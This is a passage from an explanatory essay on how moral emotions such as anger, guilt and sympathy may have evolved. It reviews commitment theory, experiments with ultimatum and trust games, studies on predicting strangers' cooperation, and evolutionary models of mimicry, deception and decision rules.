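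But living among relatives is not enough for helping to evolve. If people also compete with their neighbours for food or land, the extra children of a neighbour they help crowd out the children of other neighbours, who are relatives too. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that if competition is as local as help, these effects cancel out and helping does not evolve, no matter how large the benefit is. Kinship favours helping only if people are more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with.

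Other researchers point to competition between groups with different customs. Zefferman argues that when people deal with each other repeatedly, many patterns of behaviour are stable, so a newcomer does best to learn the local one. In one of his examples, the person doing a favour loses 1 and the person receiving it gains 8. Isolated groups are then equally likely to end up with a custom of cooperating at once or one of defecting first. But groups whose members cooperate at once are better off, so they win when groups compete.

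Copying norms makes people in a group more alike in behaviour than they are genetically, which gives selection between groups more to act on. Zefferman also cites experiments across many societies, in which a society's dependence on markets was a much better predictor of how cooperatively people played than any individual characteristic the researchers measured. That variation is hard to explain by an inherited tendency alone. Guilt and anger might then have spread because they hold people to whatever norms they have learned.

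### What culture teaches people to feel

Culture can also influence when an emotion occurs without having produced the emotion. Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, start from the view, shared by many psychologists, that people are born with a capacity for anger but need to learn a good deal before they can be angry at anything. One psychologist describes the universal trigger of anger as "a demeaning offense against me and mine", which nobody can recognise without knowing the local norms.

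The main example is the culture of honour, in which men answer insults with violence. Such cultures have arisen independently where herds are easy to steal and the state doesn't punish thieves. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the American South and some from the North. As each student walked down a corridor, a large man bumped into him and insulted him. Observers rated most of the southerners as more angry than amused, and most of the northerners as the reverse. In a second experiment, cortisol (a stress hormone) and testosterone rose much more in the southerners.

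These students came from fairly prosperous families, and herding had almost disappeared from the South generations earlier. They had inherited a norm from people for whom it was useful. According to Sripada and Stich, later research found that southerners no longer think less of a man who ignores an insult, but they expect other people to think less of him. A custom can therefore survive because people wrongly believe that others still support it.

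People also pick up harmful norms by copying common practices or successful people. Copying is usually a good policy when they can't judge a practice for themselves, but it spreads useless practices too. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon refuse to eat snake even when they know it isn't poisonous, while closely related groups nearby have no such taboo. Sripada and Stich conclude that the disgust such a taboo arouses can reduce a person's fitness.

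They say they do not disagree with Frank, only that his account is incomplete. The origin of honour cultures supports him, since it fits Pinker's point about deterrence where the law does not reach. But their argument implies that we can't assume a feeling benefits people, or benefited their ancestors, just because it is strong. Selection may have favoured the capacity for anger because it helped on average, while culture attached it to insults that a person would do better to ignore.

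### Why people refuse low offers

Akdeniz and van Veelen defend the commitment theory by examining how people behave in games. Models of cooperation explain why someone might accept a loss to benefit another person, but a responder who refuses a low offer in the ultimatum game makes both players poorer, so these models don't explain her refusal. If she cared about the proposer as a relative, she would be more willing to accept. If she were spiteful towards everyone, she would refuse, but she would also keep all the money as a trustee in the trust game, and trustees usually send some back.

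Economists often explain both kinds of behaviour by inequity aversion, a dislike of having either less or more than the other person. Suppose a responder who falls behind feels each euro of difference as a loss of two thirds of a euro. If she accepts 1 euro out of 4, the proposer gets 2 euros more than she does, and the deal is worth 1 − 1.33 = −0.33 to her, so she refuses. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that kinship would not produce such preferences, because it produces a single degree of concern for another person, which doesn't turn into hostility when that person gets ahead.

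A fixed dislike of unequal shares fails to predict several experimental results. In ultimatum games, responders refuse fewer low offers when a computer makes them, and fewer when the proposer's only alternative was even more unequal. In a trust game where the experimenter tripled whatever the first player sent, trustees returned more when the first player had chosen to send the money than when they received the same amount without anyone choosing to send it. People in these experiments respond to what others have done, as Hirshleifer's account of anger and gratitude predicts. But anger that evolved for bargaining, or a learned norm about fair treatment, would produce the same responses, so these results count mainly against fixed preferences.

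Some responders refuse a low offer even when the proposer keeps his share regardless. Inequity aversion can't explain this, because refusing makes the shares more unequal. The result is awkward for the commitment theory too, because the refusal doesn't hurt the proposer and so could not have deterred him. The refusal looks like anger persisting where it serves no purpose, which any of these theories might allow.

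Competition between groups could explain refusals if norms of equal sharing made groups more successful. A meal is worth more to a hungry person than to a well-fed one, so sharing may help the group even when the amount of food stays the same. Akdeniz and van Veelen answer with an experiment in which players divided chips worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A norm that served the group would give the responder more chips when they were worth more to her, but the players gave her fewer. The theories also differ on who benefits from a refusal. On the commitment theory, the person who refuses gains from being known to refuse, whereas on the group theory other members of the group gain. A mafia boss who destroys a business for paying too little protection money serves no common good, but businesses pay more to a boss who is known to do this.

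Habits from repeated play do not easily explain refusals of unequal offers either. If two people take turns proposing how to split 4 euros each day, and each keeps all of it on their turn, both average 2 euros a day, the same as if they had split the money equally each time. They would gain little by punishing unequal offers.

### Promises and friendship

Promises provide more direct evidence for commitment. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide the money. If the investor rejected the proposal, the investment was lost. Investors who could threaten to reject low offers got better ones, and more of them invested. Letting the other player make a promise worked even better, and players kept their promises. Uncertainty about meeting again doesn't explain why a promise makes such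 a difference in a single encounter, though a norm of keeping one's word would.

Akdeniz and van Veelen also apply the theory to friendship. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of getting 3 or nothing. If only one is lucky, he can help the other, which leaves both with 2. Friends who are committed to helping average 1.75 each, compared with 1.5 without help, although the lucky one would do better to keep his 3. People sometimes help a friend who will never be able to repay them because "you would have done the same for me". Someone who helped only to encourage later favours would have no reason to do this. Such help could still be a habit left over from relationships in which friends did repay each other, but Akdeniz and van Veelen find commitment a more convincing explanation.

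### Humans and other apes

An explanation of human morality should also explain why other apes have so much less of it. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that members of hunter-gatherer groups are about as closely related as members of chimpanzee or gorilla groups. Apes also interact repeatedly with the same individuals, but biologists find little clear reciprocity outside humans. Chimpanzees in an ultimatum game do not refuse unfair offers as people do.

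Akdeniz and van Veelen think humans are different because they face different games. People make a living through joint projects that take planning and give each partner chances to cheat. They also have language, which lets them make promises, and they can work out what others want and believe. This last ability matters because a responder's temper won't improve a proposer's offers if he can't imagine how she will react to a low one.

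In a blog post, *The key to the evolution of morality*, van Veelen says he had found Frank's book convincing years earlier but kept writing papers about the prisoner's dilemma. He suspects that researchers, himself included, preferred this game partly because it is simple. In the standard model, both players move at once and neither can respond to what the other has done, so it leaves out the sequence of moves that makes most promises and threats useful.

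The comparison with apes is evidence that kinship and repeated meetings do not fully explain these emotions. It is weaker evidence against culture, since people copy norms far more than apes do, and Akdeniz and van Veelen accept that this gives human groups a distinctive structure. Reciprocity could also be especially developed in humans. The zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock suggests that animals rarely trade favours over time because they lack the language to agree on what each owes and when. Akdeniz and van Veelen agree that language matters for reciprocity, and regard it as part of the same human way of life that creates commitment problems.

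### Who gains from a reputation for refusing

Theorists most often cite generosity to anonymous strangers and refusals of low offers, but these facts fit the theories of uncertainty, bargaining, norms and commitment about equally well, because each theory can treat laboratory behavior as a habit that was useful elsewhere. A better test is whether people who are disposed to refuse get better offers because others know it. Most experiments can't test this, as Akdeniz and van Veelen note, because the players learn nothing about each other, so a responder who refuses loses money and gets nothing in return.

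Akdeniz and van Veelen cite one exception, an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in which proposers could see what a responder had accepted or refused in earlier games with other people. Responders held out for more when their records were visible than when they were hidden, so some of them were making a calculated effort to build a reputation. But even with hidden records they refused some positive offers. Akdeniz and van Veelen take this as a sign that some responders are truly committed, and add that pretending to be committed is worthwhile only if some people really are. A learned norm or misplaced bargaining could also explain the refusals when records were hidden. Unlike those explanations, Frank's theory requires that proposers can recognise a responder who will refuse before she has refused anything.

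## Whether motives can be read and whether the signs can be faked

The commitment theory holds only if people can recognise a temper or a conscience in someone who has not yet acted on it. In 1993 Frank and two psychologists, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, published an experiment testing whether strangers can do this.

### Guessing what a stranger will do

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports that students who had talked for half an hour predicted better than chance whether they would cooperate with one another. The 99 students talked in groups of three, knowing that they would play a prisoner's dilemma afterwards. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two and predicted what those two would do. Two cooperators earned $2 each and two defectors $1 each, while a student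 who defected against a cooperator earned $3 and left the other with nothing. Anyone who planned to defect therefore had a reason to seem friendly during the conversation.

Random guesses about who will cooperate can be right more than half the time, so accuracy above 50 percent is not necessarily better than chance. If 70 percent of players cooperate, someone who predicts cooperation for 80 percent of them at random will be right 62 percent of the time. Sparks and colleagues allow for this by using an odds ratio, which is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that he predicts it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means the guesser has no skill.

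They combined six studies: the original, replications by Jeannette Brosig and by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues, and three of their own. The pooled ratio was 2.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. At that ratio, if guessers expected cooperation from 60 of every 100 defectors, they would expect it from 77 of every 100 cooperators. The separate results calculated for four of the studies vary widely.

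| Study | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

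Players in the first of the new studies showed no skill at guessing, perhaps because larger groups gave them less chance to get to know each partner. Players in the third did best, but their choices were not anonymous. Without that study, the pooled ratio is 1.99. But the researchers also left out players who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including these players would have made the guessers look more accurate.

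These experiments may not have tested the kind of honesty Frank's theory is about. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who have just talked face to face at their own university may behave as though their choices could have consequences for them later, whatever the experimenter tells them. Players who cooperate for that reason are being prudent, so a partner who predicts their cooperation has not detected a conscience.

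### Small talk before an unannounced game

If players know about the game in advance, they can make promises about it, and a good judge of lies will predict their choices well even if she can't tell an honest character from a dishonest one. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, removed this advantage by having 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes before announcing a prisoner's dilemma. Each student could keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double.

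The students cooperated in 66 percent of their choices. Their guesses about how a partner had treated them were right 109 times out of 206, when chance would have given about 108. More than 90 percent of the students treated both partners alike, so there was a consistent tendency to detect. But the guessers seem to have relied on their own choices instead of on their partners. In 87 percent of cases, they expected a partner to make the same choice they had made towards that partner.

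Manson and colleagues also counted how often each student crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face. In an earlier experiment, David DeSteno and colleagues had found that people who made these gestures more often were less generous to a stranger, and that people expected less generosity from a robot that made them. In Manson's experiment, the gestures predicted neither who would defect nor whom others expected to defect. People may therefore distrust gestures that are weak evidence of how someone will behave.

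Another result suggests that some people pass as more cooperative than they are. A questionnaire measured each student's callousness and willingness to manipulate others. Students with high scores were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. Yet partners expected more cooperation from high scorers than from other students, once Manson and colleagues controlled for the partners' own choices. Manson and colleagues think charm may be part of how such people live by selective cheating.

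People may find it easier to read motives when they watch a conversation than when they take part in it. Seventy people who saw a video of a conversation without knowing about the game made 228 correct guesses out of 409, compared with about 210 expected by chance. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. All of the apparent skill came from people judging the opposite sex, which the researchers had not predicted. Another 35 people who knew about the game before they watched did no better than chance.

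For *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, Schniter and Shields (2024) filmed students just before they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked people around the world to guess the students' choices from videos, photographs, a label giving only the student's gender, or no such information. The raters guessed again after seeing what each student did in the first round. As the title indicates, people can predict cooperation better than chance from little information. But the first-round record helps only someone who meets a player after that player has dealt with somebody else.

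People can therefore probably predict cooperation to some extent, and do it best when they can openly discuss the game. This fits the commitment theory's case of a trustee who promises to return the money. It fits Frank's lost envelope less well, because the owner has to judge what someone would do in a situation the two have never discussed.

### Smiles, scowls and apologies

People may be able to read each other's intentions from their faces. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, review experiments on whether facial expressions make promises and threats believable. In one, they filmed people talking freely before a prisoner's dilemma and coded their facial muscle movements. A felt smile tightens the muscle around the eyes, which a faked one usually does not.

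People who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, whether or not their smiles had the mark of real feeling. Frank's theory predicts that smiles are informative because real feelings are hard to fake, but that doesn't explain why smiles without the mark would be informative too. Perhaps most people who had decided to cooperate were in a friendly mood and had no reason to hide it.

The smiles also had no reliable effect on the people who saw them. Reed and DeScioli suggest that these people may have doubted the smiles, or believed them and seen a chance to take advantage. Either way, honest people might not get the cooperation their honesty is supposed to earn. Some other experiments have found that people who receive more smiles cooperate more, so the question is open.

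The evidence on anger is more favourable to Frank. In an online ultimatum game over one dollar, the responder first sent the proposer a written demand and a short video of her face. She was in fact an actress, trained to look either angry or neutral. Proposers offered more if she looked angry when she demanded 70 percent of the money, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 percent.

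This is the pattern we should expect if anger makes a doubtful threat credible. Responders often refuse offers below half, so a proposer can believe a demand for half without any further sign. Few people would turn down 50 cents of a dollar because they wanted 70, so someone who threatens to do so has to look as though she means it. If angry faces worked by frightening or upsetting proposers, they should have raised offers for both demands.

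The same experiment casts some doubt on the claim that anger is hard to fake. The actress was following a script and had no stake in the dollar, yet proposers paid her more. A person without any temper could therefore profit by learning to fake anger. The act may be harder to keep up in a long conversation than in a short video, but the experiment did not test this.

Words are even easier to produce than expressions, and they too can restore trust. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014), in *Predictable and predictive emotions*, had trustees promise a return on an investment. Investors then decided whether to invest, and trustees decided how much to give back. The experimenters then announced an unexpected second game and let trustees send a message beforehand. Participants also reported their feelings about the first game, including guilt, anger and pride. These feelings followed predictably from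 how the game had gone, and they predicted whether trustees would apologise and whether investors would trust them again.

Apologies from people who have broken a promise often work. Schniter and Sheremeta explain that messages that are easy to send can remain believable because others later punish a liar or refuse to deal with him. This gives a truster good reason to believe a neighbour, but not someone she will never meet again. They also cite evidence that people across very different cultures recognise basic emotions in faces and voices, and that strong emotional expression is difficult to imitate. But when a truster decides whether to hand over money, she needs to know whether the trustee would feel guilty about betraying her, and even one with a strong conscience shows no guilt yet because he has done nothing wrong.

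### The green beard

The more reliably a sign identified honest people, the more a dishonest person would gain by having it too. Biologists discuss this problem in terms of green beards. In 1964 Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its bearers a visible mark, lets them notice the mark in others, and makes them help anyone who has it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as his example of the mark. Such a gene could spread because its bearers would help one another, even if they were not relatives.

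Real green beards exist, mainly in microbes. In one species of social amoeba, a gene makes a protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells. When food runs out, cells with the gene join together and leave behind those without it. A cell can hardly show the mark without cooperating, because the protein that serves as the mark also binds the cells together. Human honesty presumably depends on many genes and on upbringing, so a mutation might remove a person's conscience without removing its outward signs.

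In the prisoner's dilemma, a bearded mutant who defects would earn 6 from each bearded cooperator, while cooperators earn only 4 from one another. His descendants would multiply until the beard no longer identified cooperators, and cooperators who still relied on it would die out.

*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* (Koliofotis, 2021) shows that Frank's formal model avoids this outcome by leaving out defectors who have the sign of honesty. If honesty and its sign can vary separately, there are four possible types, since cooperators and defectors can each have the sign or lack it. Frank's model includes only cooperators who have the sign and defectors who lack it. Adding defectors who have the sign is enough to destroy cooperation, and nothing in the model justifies excluding them.

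Frank argued elsewhere that the signs of emotion are hard to fake, partly because they are complex. Defectors would need many mutations to copy them, and the first few would bring no benefit. Frank had in mind the viceroy butterfly, which evolved to resemble another species, the monarch. Heath and Rioux (2018), two of the critics whom Koliofotis answers, reply that a mimic can descend from honest people who already had the whole sign, and lose only the disposition to cooperate.

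Frank's other defence is that honest people's signs can mutate too, so mimics would have to keep copying new ones. But a new sign doesn't help the first cooperator who has it until they find another with the same sign, whereas the first mimic benefits at once. In simulations with changing signs, cooperation therefore tends to come in short bursts between long periods of selfishness, unless something else, such as living among relatives, keeps cooperators together. Groups could change their signs faster by imitation than by mutation, but a sign that people adopt because it is useful is unlike a blush, which Frank valued because people can't control it.

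### One cause for the sign and the act

Koliofotis thinks Frank's book contains a better defence than Frank's model does, and calls it the red beard. In the green-beard story, a gene or a pair of linked genes produces a mark and a behaviour. In the red-beard story, selection acts on an emotion that causes both. Sympathy, for example, makes a person cooperate and also shows in his face. A mutation that stopped him cooperating by removing his sympathy would also change his face, so it could not make him a mimic.

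This makes the sign an index, biologists' term for a signal that is honest because of how the body works. Signals can also stay honest because they take more resources than a cheat can spare, or because others punish cheats. The red beard relies on neither. The emotion also need not have evolved as a signal, since on Frank's account it may first have spread as a remedy for impatience.

Koliofotis argues that no one would benefit if selection removed the emotion, the sign and the honesty together, because people with the emotion attract cooperation worth more than what they give up. He also argues that the brain's mechanisms for expressing an emotion and for acting on it probably overlap, because evolution usually modifies existing parts. A change to one would therefore often affect the other, whereas selection could change either alone if they were separate.

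The defence is sound if every mutation that affects cooperation does so by changing the emotion. But a mutation could instead weaken the link between the emotion and the act, so that the mutant would feel guilty and look guilty but still cheat. Frank's comparison of guilt to a tax illustrates this, because people sometimes pay a tax on an activity and continue to do it.

Even if the sign always matches the strength of the feeling, a mimic could still pass as honest. In the trust game, a trustee stays honest only if guilt would feel worse than losing 1. Someone whose guilt feels as bad as losing 1.1 will honour the trust and someone whose guilt feels as bad as losing 0.9 will cheat, but their faces should look almost the same. Selection could therefore favour a slightly weaker conscience with a nearly unchanged expression. Koliofotis accepts that emotional signs are a matter of degree, and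 says that cooperators and defectors need to look different only on average.

The red beard makes complete mimicry less likely than critics suppose, but people may still vary a good deal in how far their faces can be trusted. Neither side can settle from evolutionary theory alone how closely the human brain links expression to conduct. Koliofotis himself leaves it to experiments to show whether particular emotions go with particular expressions and behaviour.

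### When cunning evolves too

Samuelson had complained that the indirect evolutionary approach takes the observability of preferences for granted. He and the economist Arthur Robson later argued that a complete theory would have to explain how preferences, the signs of them and people's reactions to those signs all evolve. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) moves toward such a theory by letting selection act on people's ability to deceive.

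Each person in the model inherits preferences and a level of cunning. More cunning lowers fitness, because a larger brain uses more energy or because learning to deceive takes time away from learning other things. When two people meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences, hides her own, and makes him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. If she fails, or if the two are equally cunning, each sees the other's preferences correctly.

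Suppose everyone cooperates and nobody has any extra cunning. A mutant with ordinary cunning can't gain by defecting, because the others see through him and defect in return. A more cunning mutant will sometimes get away with it. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is stable against her if

gain from cheating ≤ cost of extra cunning ÷ chance of deceiving.

The prisoner's dilemma has a gain of 6 − 4 = 2. Let the extra cunning cost 0.5.

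| Chance of deceiving | Cost ÷ chance | Mutant earns | Others earn | Cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.9 | 4 | stable |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 4.5 | 4 | unstable |

When several levels of cunning are possible, whether cooperation survives depends on the level with the lowest ratio of payoff lost to chance of success. If one level lowers the payoff by 0.5 for a 0.2 chance of success and another lowers it by 0.9 for a 0.6 chance, the second level reduces the ratio from 2.5 to 1.5 and cooperation fails.

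The result covers games in which no two outcomes give the same payoffs. The game must also let each player punish the other by keeping the other's payoff below what both would get by cooperating, as defecting does in the prisoner's dilemma. In such games a stable population always behaves efficiently, and everyone in it has the lowest level of cunning, since nobody gains by being more cunning when all behave alike. If the condition fails, the population has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin suspect that it would then cycle between times when nearly everyone is naive and cooperative and times when people of different cunning exploit one another.

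Frank's theory could therefore survive the existence of mimics if good mimicry takes enough effort or resources. The model also puts honest people at an unrealistic disadvantage in one way, because it gives liars more control over what their victims believe than real liars usually have.

The model also favours them by assuming that whenever deception fails, everyone sees everyone else's preferences perfectly. Heller and Mohlin also examine a version in which people who have not been deceived see a partner's type only with some probability and otherwise learn nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is then never stable, no matter how much cunning reduces fitness and even if recognition is almost certain.

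A likely reason is that honest people must prefer to defect as soon as they expect any cheating, or mutants who cheat only occasionally will profit and spread. When honest people can recognise everyone, they can direct this suspicion at the mutants. But when they sometimes can't identify a partner, even a few mutants give them a reason to defect against all unidentified partners, including honest ones.

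The test of stability is very strict, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. Honest people might remain common in a population that never stabilizes, as they do in the cycles that Rtischev describes. Heller and Mohlin suggest that such cases may need a weaker test, or a model that follows the population over time. But nobody has measured how much being a good liar reduces fitness, so we can use the model to identify which quantities matter, but not to determine whether honest people would win.

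### Whether better than chance is good enough

Fehr and Fischbacher have argued that the accuracy found in the experiments is too low for selection to favour conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if they expect their partner to. In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), they accept that people who have met face to face and exchanged promises predict each other's choices better than chance. They attribute this to the large number of conditional cooperators, whose behaviour makes choices in the game predictable. But they found that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, so if income stands for fitness, selection would favour the selfish.

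The trust game shows how both findings can be true. If half the trustees feel enough guilt to honour a trust, half feel none, and trusters judge them with the average accuracy Sparks and colleagues found, then trusters trust 77 percent of the guilt-prone and 60 percent of the guiltless. A trustee gets 1 if the truster keeps her money. If she hands it over, a guilt-prone trustee gets 2 and a guiltless one gets 3. The guilt-prone therefore average 1.77 and the guiltless 2.20.

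Trusters gain from their judgement in this example. About 56 percent of the trustees they choose are honest, so they get 1.12 on average by trusting, compared with 1 if they kept their money. People could therefore have evolved to read faces because doing so benefits them, even if it does too little for the honest people whose faces they read.

Guilt is advantageous in this game only if trusters are more than twice as likely to trust the guilt-prone as the guiltless. With an odds ratio of 2.19, this happens only when they trust fewer than 8 percent of the guiltless, which means they also turn away more than four fifths of the guilt-prone. But Sparks and colleagues found that people tended to expect more cooperation than they got. If the odds ratio is 1.99, as it is without their third study, guilt is never advantageous at these payoffs.

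The answer depends heavily on how much the trustee gets by cheating. In the next table, only that amount changes, and the odds ratio stays at 2.19.

| Trustee gets by cheating | Guilt is advantageous if trusters trust fewer than |
| --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 8% of the guiltless |
| 2.5 | 39% of the guiltless |
| 2.2 | 69% of the guiltless |

A weak ability to read people could thus support honesty where cheating brings only a little more than cooperating, but not easily where it brings much more, as with an envelope containing $1,000. The calculation assumes that the odds ratio stays the same however strict trusters are, which no experiment has established.

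Frank (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, denies that these findings threaten his view. He holds that economists may assume that people have tastes beyond self-interest only if they can plausibly show that such tastes do not make it harder for people to acquire resources. By that standard, the incomes in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment are evidence against a taste for honesty, at least in the conditions they studied.

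Frank has a stronger case if those laboratory conditions are unlike ordinary life. Laboratory players usually have to play with whoever is in their group, whereas the cooperators in Frank's theory choose their partners. A truster with twenty candidates can be strict and pick the one who seems most honest, even if she turns away many others who would have treated her well. This strictness makes guilt advantageous in the calculation.

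People also usually know a business partner or friend for longer than half an hour, but the evidence on acquainted pairs is too thin to support either side. Brosig's study included a few such pairs, and all of their predictions were correct. In the first study by Sparks and colleagues, acquainted players were right 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance. Even high accuracy between friends would not show that they can see a motive directly, because friends can learn from each other's past behavior. A friend who expects to keep the friendship also has reasons to be honest that do not depend on guilt.

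## Whether selection still favours preferences when it can choose decision rules

Honesty can spread if people can read one another well enough, but that doesn't explain why selection made them feel guilty. A trustee who carried out the best plan without any feelings would gain just as much from being readable. The indirect evolutionary approach can't explain the guilt either, because only preferences can mutate in its models. A smaller group of models lets different decision rules compete.

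### Agents who ignore everyone else

In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton add a new kind of agent to Bester and Güth's game of joint effort. This agent makes the same effort whoever its partner is, and the partner knows this in advance. The other agents still have visible preferences and respond to what they expect from their partners.

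Ignoring a partner can be useful. In the shared lake, spiteful fishers did well because selfish fishers cut back when they met them. A fisher who catches the same amount whoever the partner is doesn't give spiteful partners that advantage.

With *m* at 1 and *k* at 0.5, two kinds of population can now last. In one, everybody makes the selfish effort of 0.667 out of fixed habit and earns 0.444. In the other, everybody is an altruist with an *α* of 1/3, makes an effort of 0.75 and earns 0.469. No mutant can do better than the residents in either population, but some can do equally well and may drift in. Selfish reasoners can join the first population, because they also choose 0.667, and agents with a fixed effort of 0.75 can join the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the same result for a general class of symmetric two-player games. Altruism or spite is still possible in these games but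 is no longer the only stable outcome.

### When thinking lowers fitness

An agent with a fixed habit has less to work out than one who responds to each partner. Suppose working out a response lowers fitness by 0.001, so the altruists now earn 0.468. A mutant with a fixed effort of 0.75 gets the same treatment from them without working out a response, so it earns 0.469 and spreads.

A population of these mutants doesn't last either. They never react to anyone, so a newcomer with a fixed effort of 0.69 can earn 0.473 against them. Lower efforts keep winning until everyone reaches 0.667, where no other effort does better. This selfish habit is evolutionarily stable however little thinking reduces fitness. Altruism fails here, as it does when hidden, because partners don't adjust to it.

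Such a tiny cost decides the outcome because the habit otherwise does exactly as well as the altruism it replaces. A conditional strategy can survive a small cost if its advantage is larger. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), for example, players who follow conditional rules coexist with unconditional defectors, and a small cost of following the rules lowers the conditional players' stable share without eliminating them.

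The secret handshake is also less effective when thinking lowers fitness. Mutants who use it act like residents when they meet residents but cooperate with each other. If treating partners differently takes more thought than following a habit, these mutants do worse than the residents whenever they meet a resident, and nearly all their partners are residents when mutants are rare.

### One motive for many games

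A habit that suits one game may be wrong for another. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, point out that people must rely on a limited set of norms and emotions, which apply to broad classes of interaction. They therefore study the evolution of reciprocity in agents who randomly face either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, in which the receiver cannot refuse the offer.

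DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar idea precise by lowering an agent's fitness by *P* for each number it stores and by *R* if it reasons. An agent with a different habit for each of ten games loses 10*P*, while an agent that applies one value of *α* to all ten loses *P* + *R*. Preferences therefore reduce fitness less than habits do when *R* is less than 9*P*. Once most agents respond to one another again, visible altruism or spite can regain its advantage.

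They tested this by simulating ten agents over 30 rounds. The agents divided their time between two versions of the joint effort game with different values of *k*. In each round, an agent usually switched to whatever strategy would do best against a randomly chosen member of the population, but occasionally switched to a random one. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that this resembles learning more than genetic inheritance. They set *R* at 0.00001 and, in most of the experiments, set *P* at roughly the lowest value that let agents with preferences take over almost every time.

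| What the experiment varied | What evolved |
| --- | --- |
| *k* in one game, from −0.9 to 0.9, with *k* near zero in the other | Altruism when *k* was well above zero, spite when it was well below, and almost neither between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Time spent in a game with a *k* of −0.5, with the rest in a game with a *k* of 0.5 | Less altruism as rivalry took up more time, but still some when the two games were equally common |
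| Time spent in a strongly rivalrous game, with the rest in a weakly cooperative one | Spite of roughly constant strength once rivalry took up more than about a tenth of the time |
| *P*, from 0 to 0.002 | Selfish behaviour at zero, an unstable mixture at middling values, and preferences in every mix of games at 0.0015 |

When the two games were almost identical, or one of them was extremely rare, a single fixed action won. The preferences that evolved did not always benefit the population. When agents spent 90 percent of their time in the rivalrous game, a *P* of 0.0015 led to almost the lowest total payoffs of any value tested.

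DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that *P* may seem unrealistically large compared with *R*, since 0.0015 is 150 times 0.00001. They reply that an agent develops a general ability to reason only once, but must learn a separate habit for each situation and recognise when to use it. The required *P* is also small compared with the payoffs, since two selfish players earn 0.444 each when *k* is 0.5 and 0.16 each when *k* is −0.5.

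A more serious limitation is that altruism's only new competitor in this model is a fixed habit, the crudest decision rule. Like altruism, the planning trustee's rule covers every game, and it doesn't need a stored value of *α*. The model therefore explains why selection might favour a general motive over a long list of habits, but doesn't compare that motive with a general rule for planning.

### Threats without anger

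In *Evolution of the social contract* (1996), Skyrms studied a population whose members follow inherited or copied strategies, without motives or reasoning. According to Vanderschraaf (2025), in *"Anything Goes" in an Ultimatum Game?*, proposers in Skyrms's simplified ultimatum game offer either half or some smaller share, and responders can have any of the four possible patterns of acceptance and refusal. Skyrms found that some strategies, such as refusing a low offer, can persist even though another strategy would never do worse and would sometimes do better. Refusing a low offer violates what Skyrms (2008), in *Commitment*, calls modular rationality, which is close to step-by-step rationality.

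The 4-euro game shows how a threat can survive if responders rarely have to carry it out. Suppose everyone offers 2 euros, and 60 percent of responders would refuse an offer of 1. A mutant that offers 1 keeps 3 euros if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise, so it averages 1.2 euros while other proposers earn 2, and it soon disappears. The refusers lose a euro each time they meet the mutant, so their share of the population falls slightly. Once it has gone, they do as well as everyone else, because nobody makes the offers they would refuse.

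Refusers are safe only while they make up more than a third of the population. Below that, a low offer earns the proposer more than 2 euros on average. If low offers keep reappearing, they may slowly reduce the refusers' share to a third unless new mutations replace the refusers that are lost. Still, van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, reports that evolutionary models have stable states in which responders refuse low but positive offers.

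Vanderschraaf shows that the outcome depends on which responses are possible. In one of his games, a proposer offers one to five slices of a six-slice pie. When responders could have any of the 32 possible patterns of accepting or rejecting the five offers, populations most often ended up with the lowest offer. When responders could choose only a minimum they would accept, offers usually settled well above the lowest.

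This is probably because the patterns include odd ones, such as accepting one piece but refusing two. If all 32 are equally common, half of responders accept any given offer, so a proposer does best by offering one piece, which earns 2.5 on average. If responders instead have minimums from one to five pieces, all equally common, an offer of one piece is accepted only a fifth of the time and earns 1 on average. An offer of three is accepted three fifths of the time and earns 1.8, more than any other offer.

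Vanderschraaf thinks that real people consider only the responses that seem natural to them. Emotion could limit the responses too. A responder whose resentment grows as the offer shrinks has a minimum she will accept, so if she would refuse two pieces, she would also refuse one. Resentment might therefore help threats evolve both by making each threat believable and by ruling out odd patterns of response, such as refusing two pieces but accepting one.

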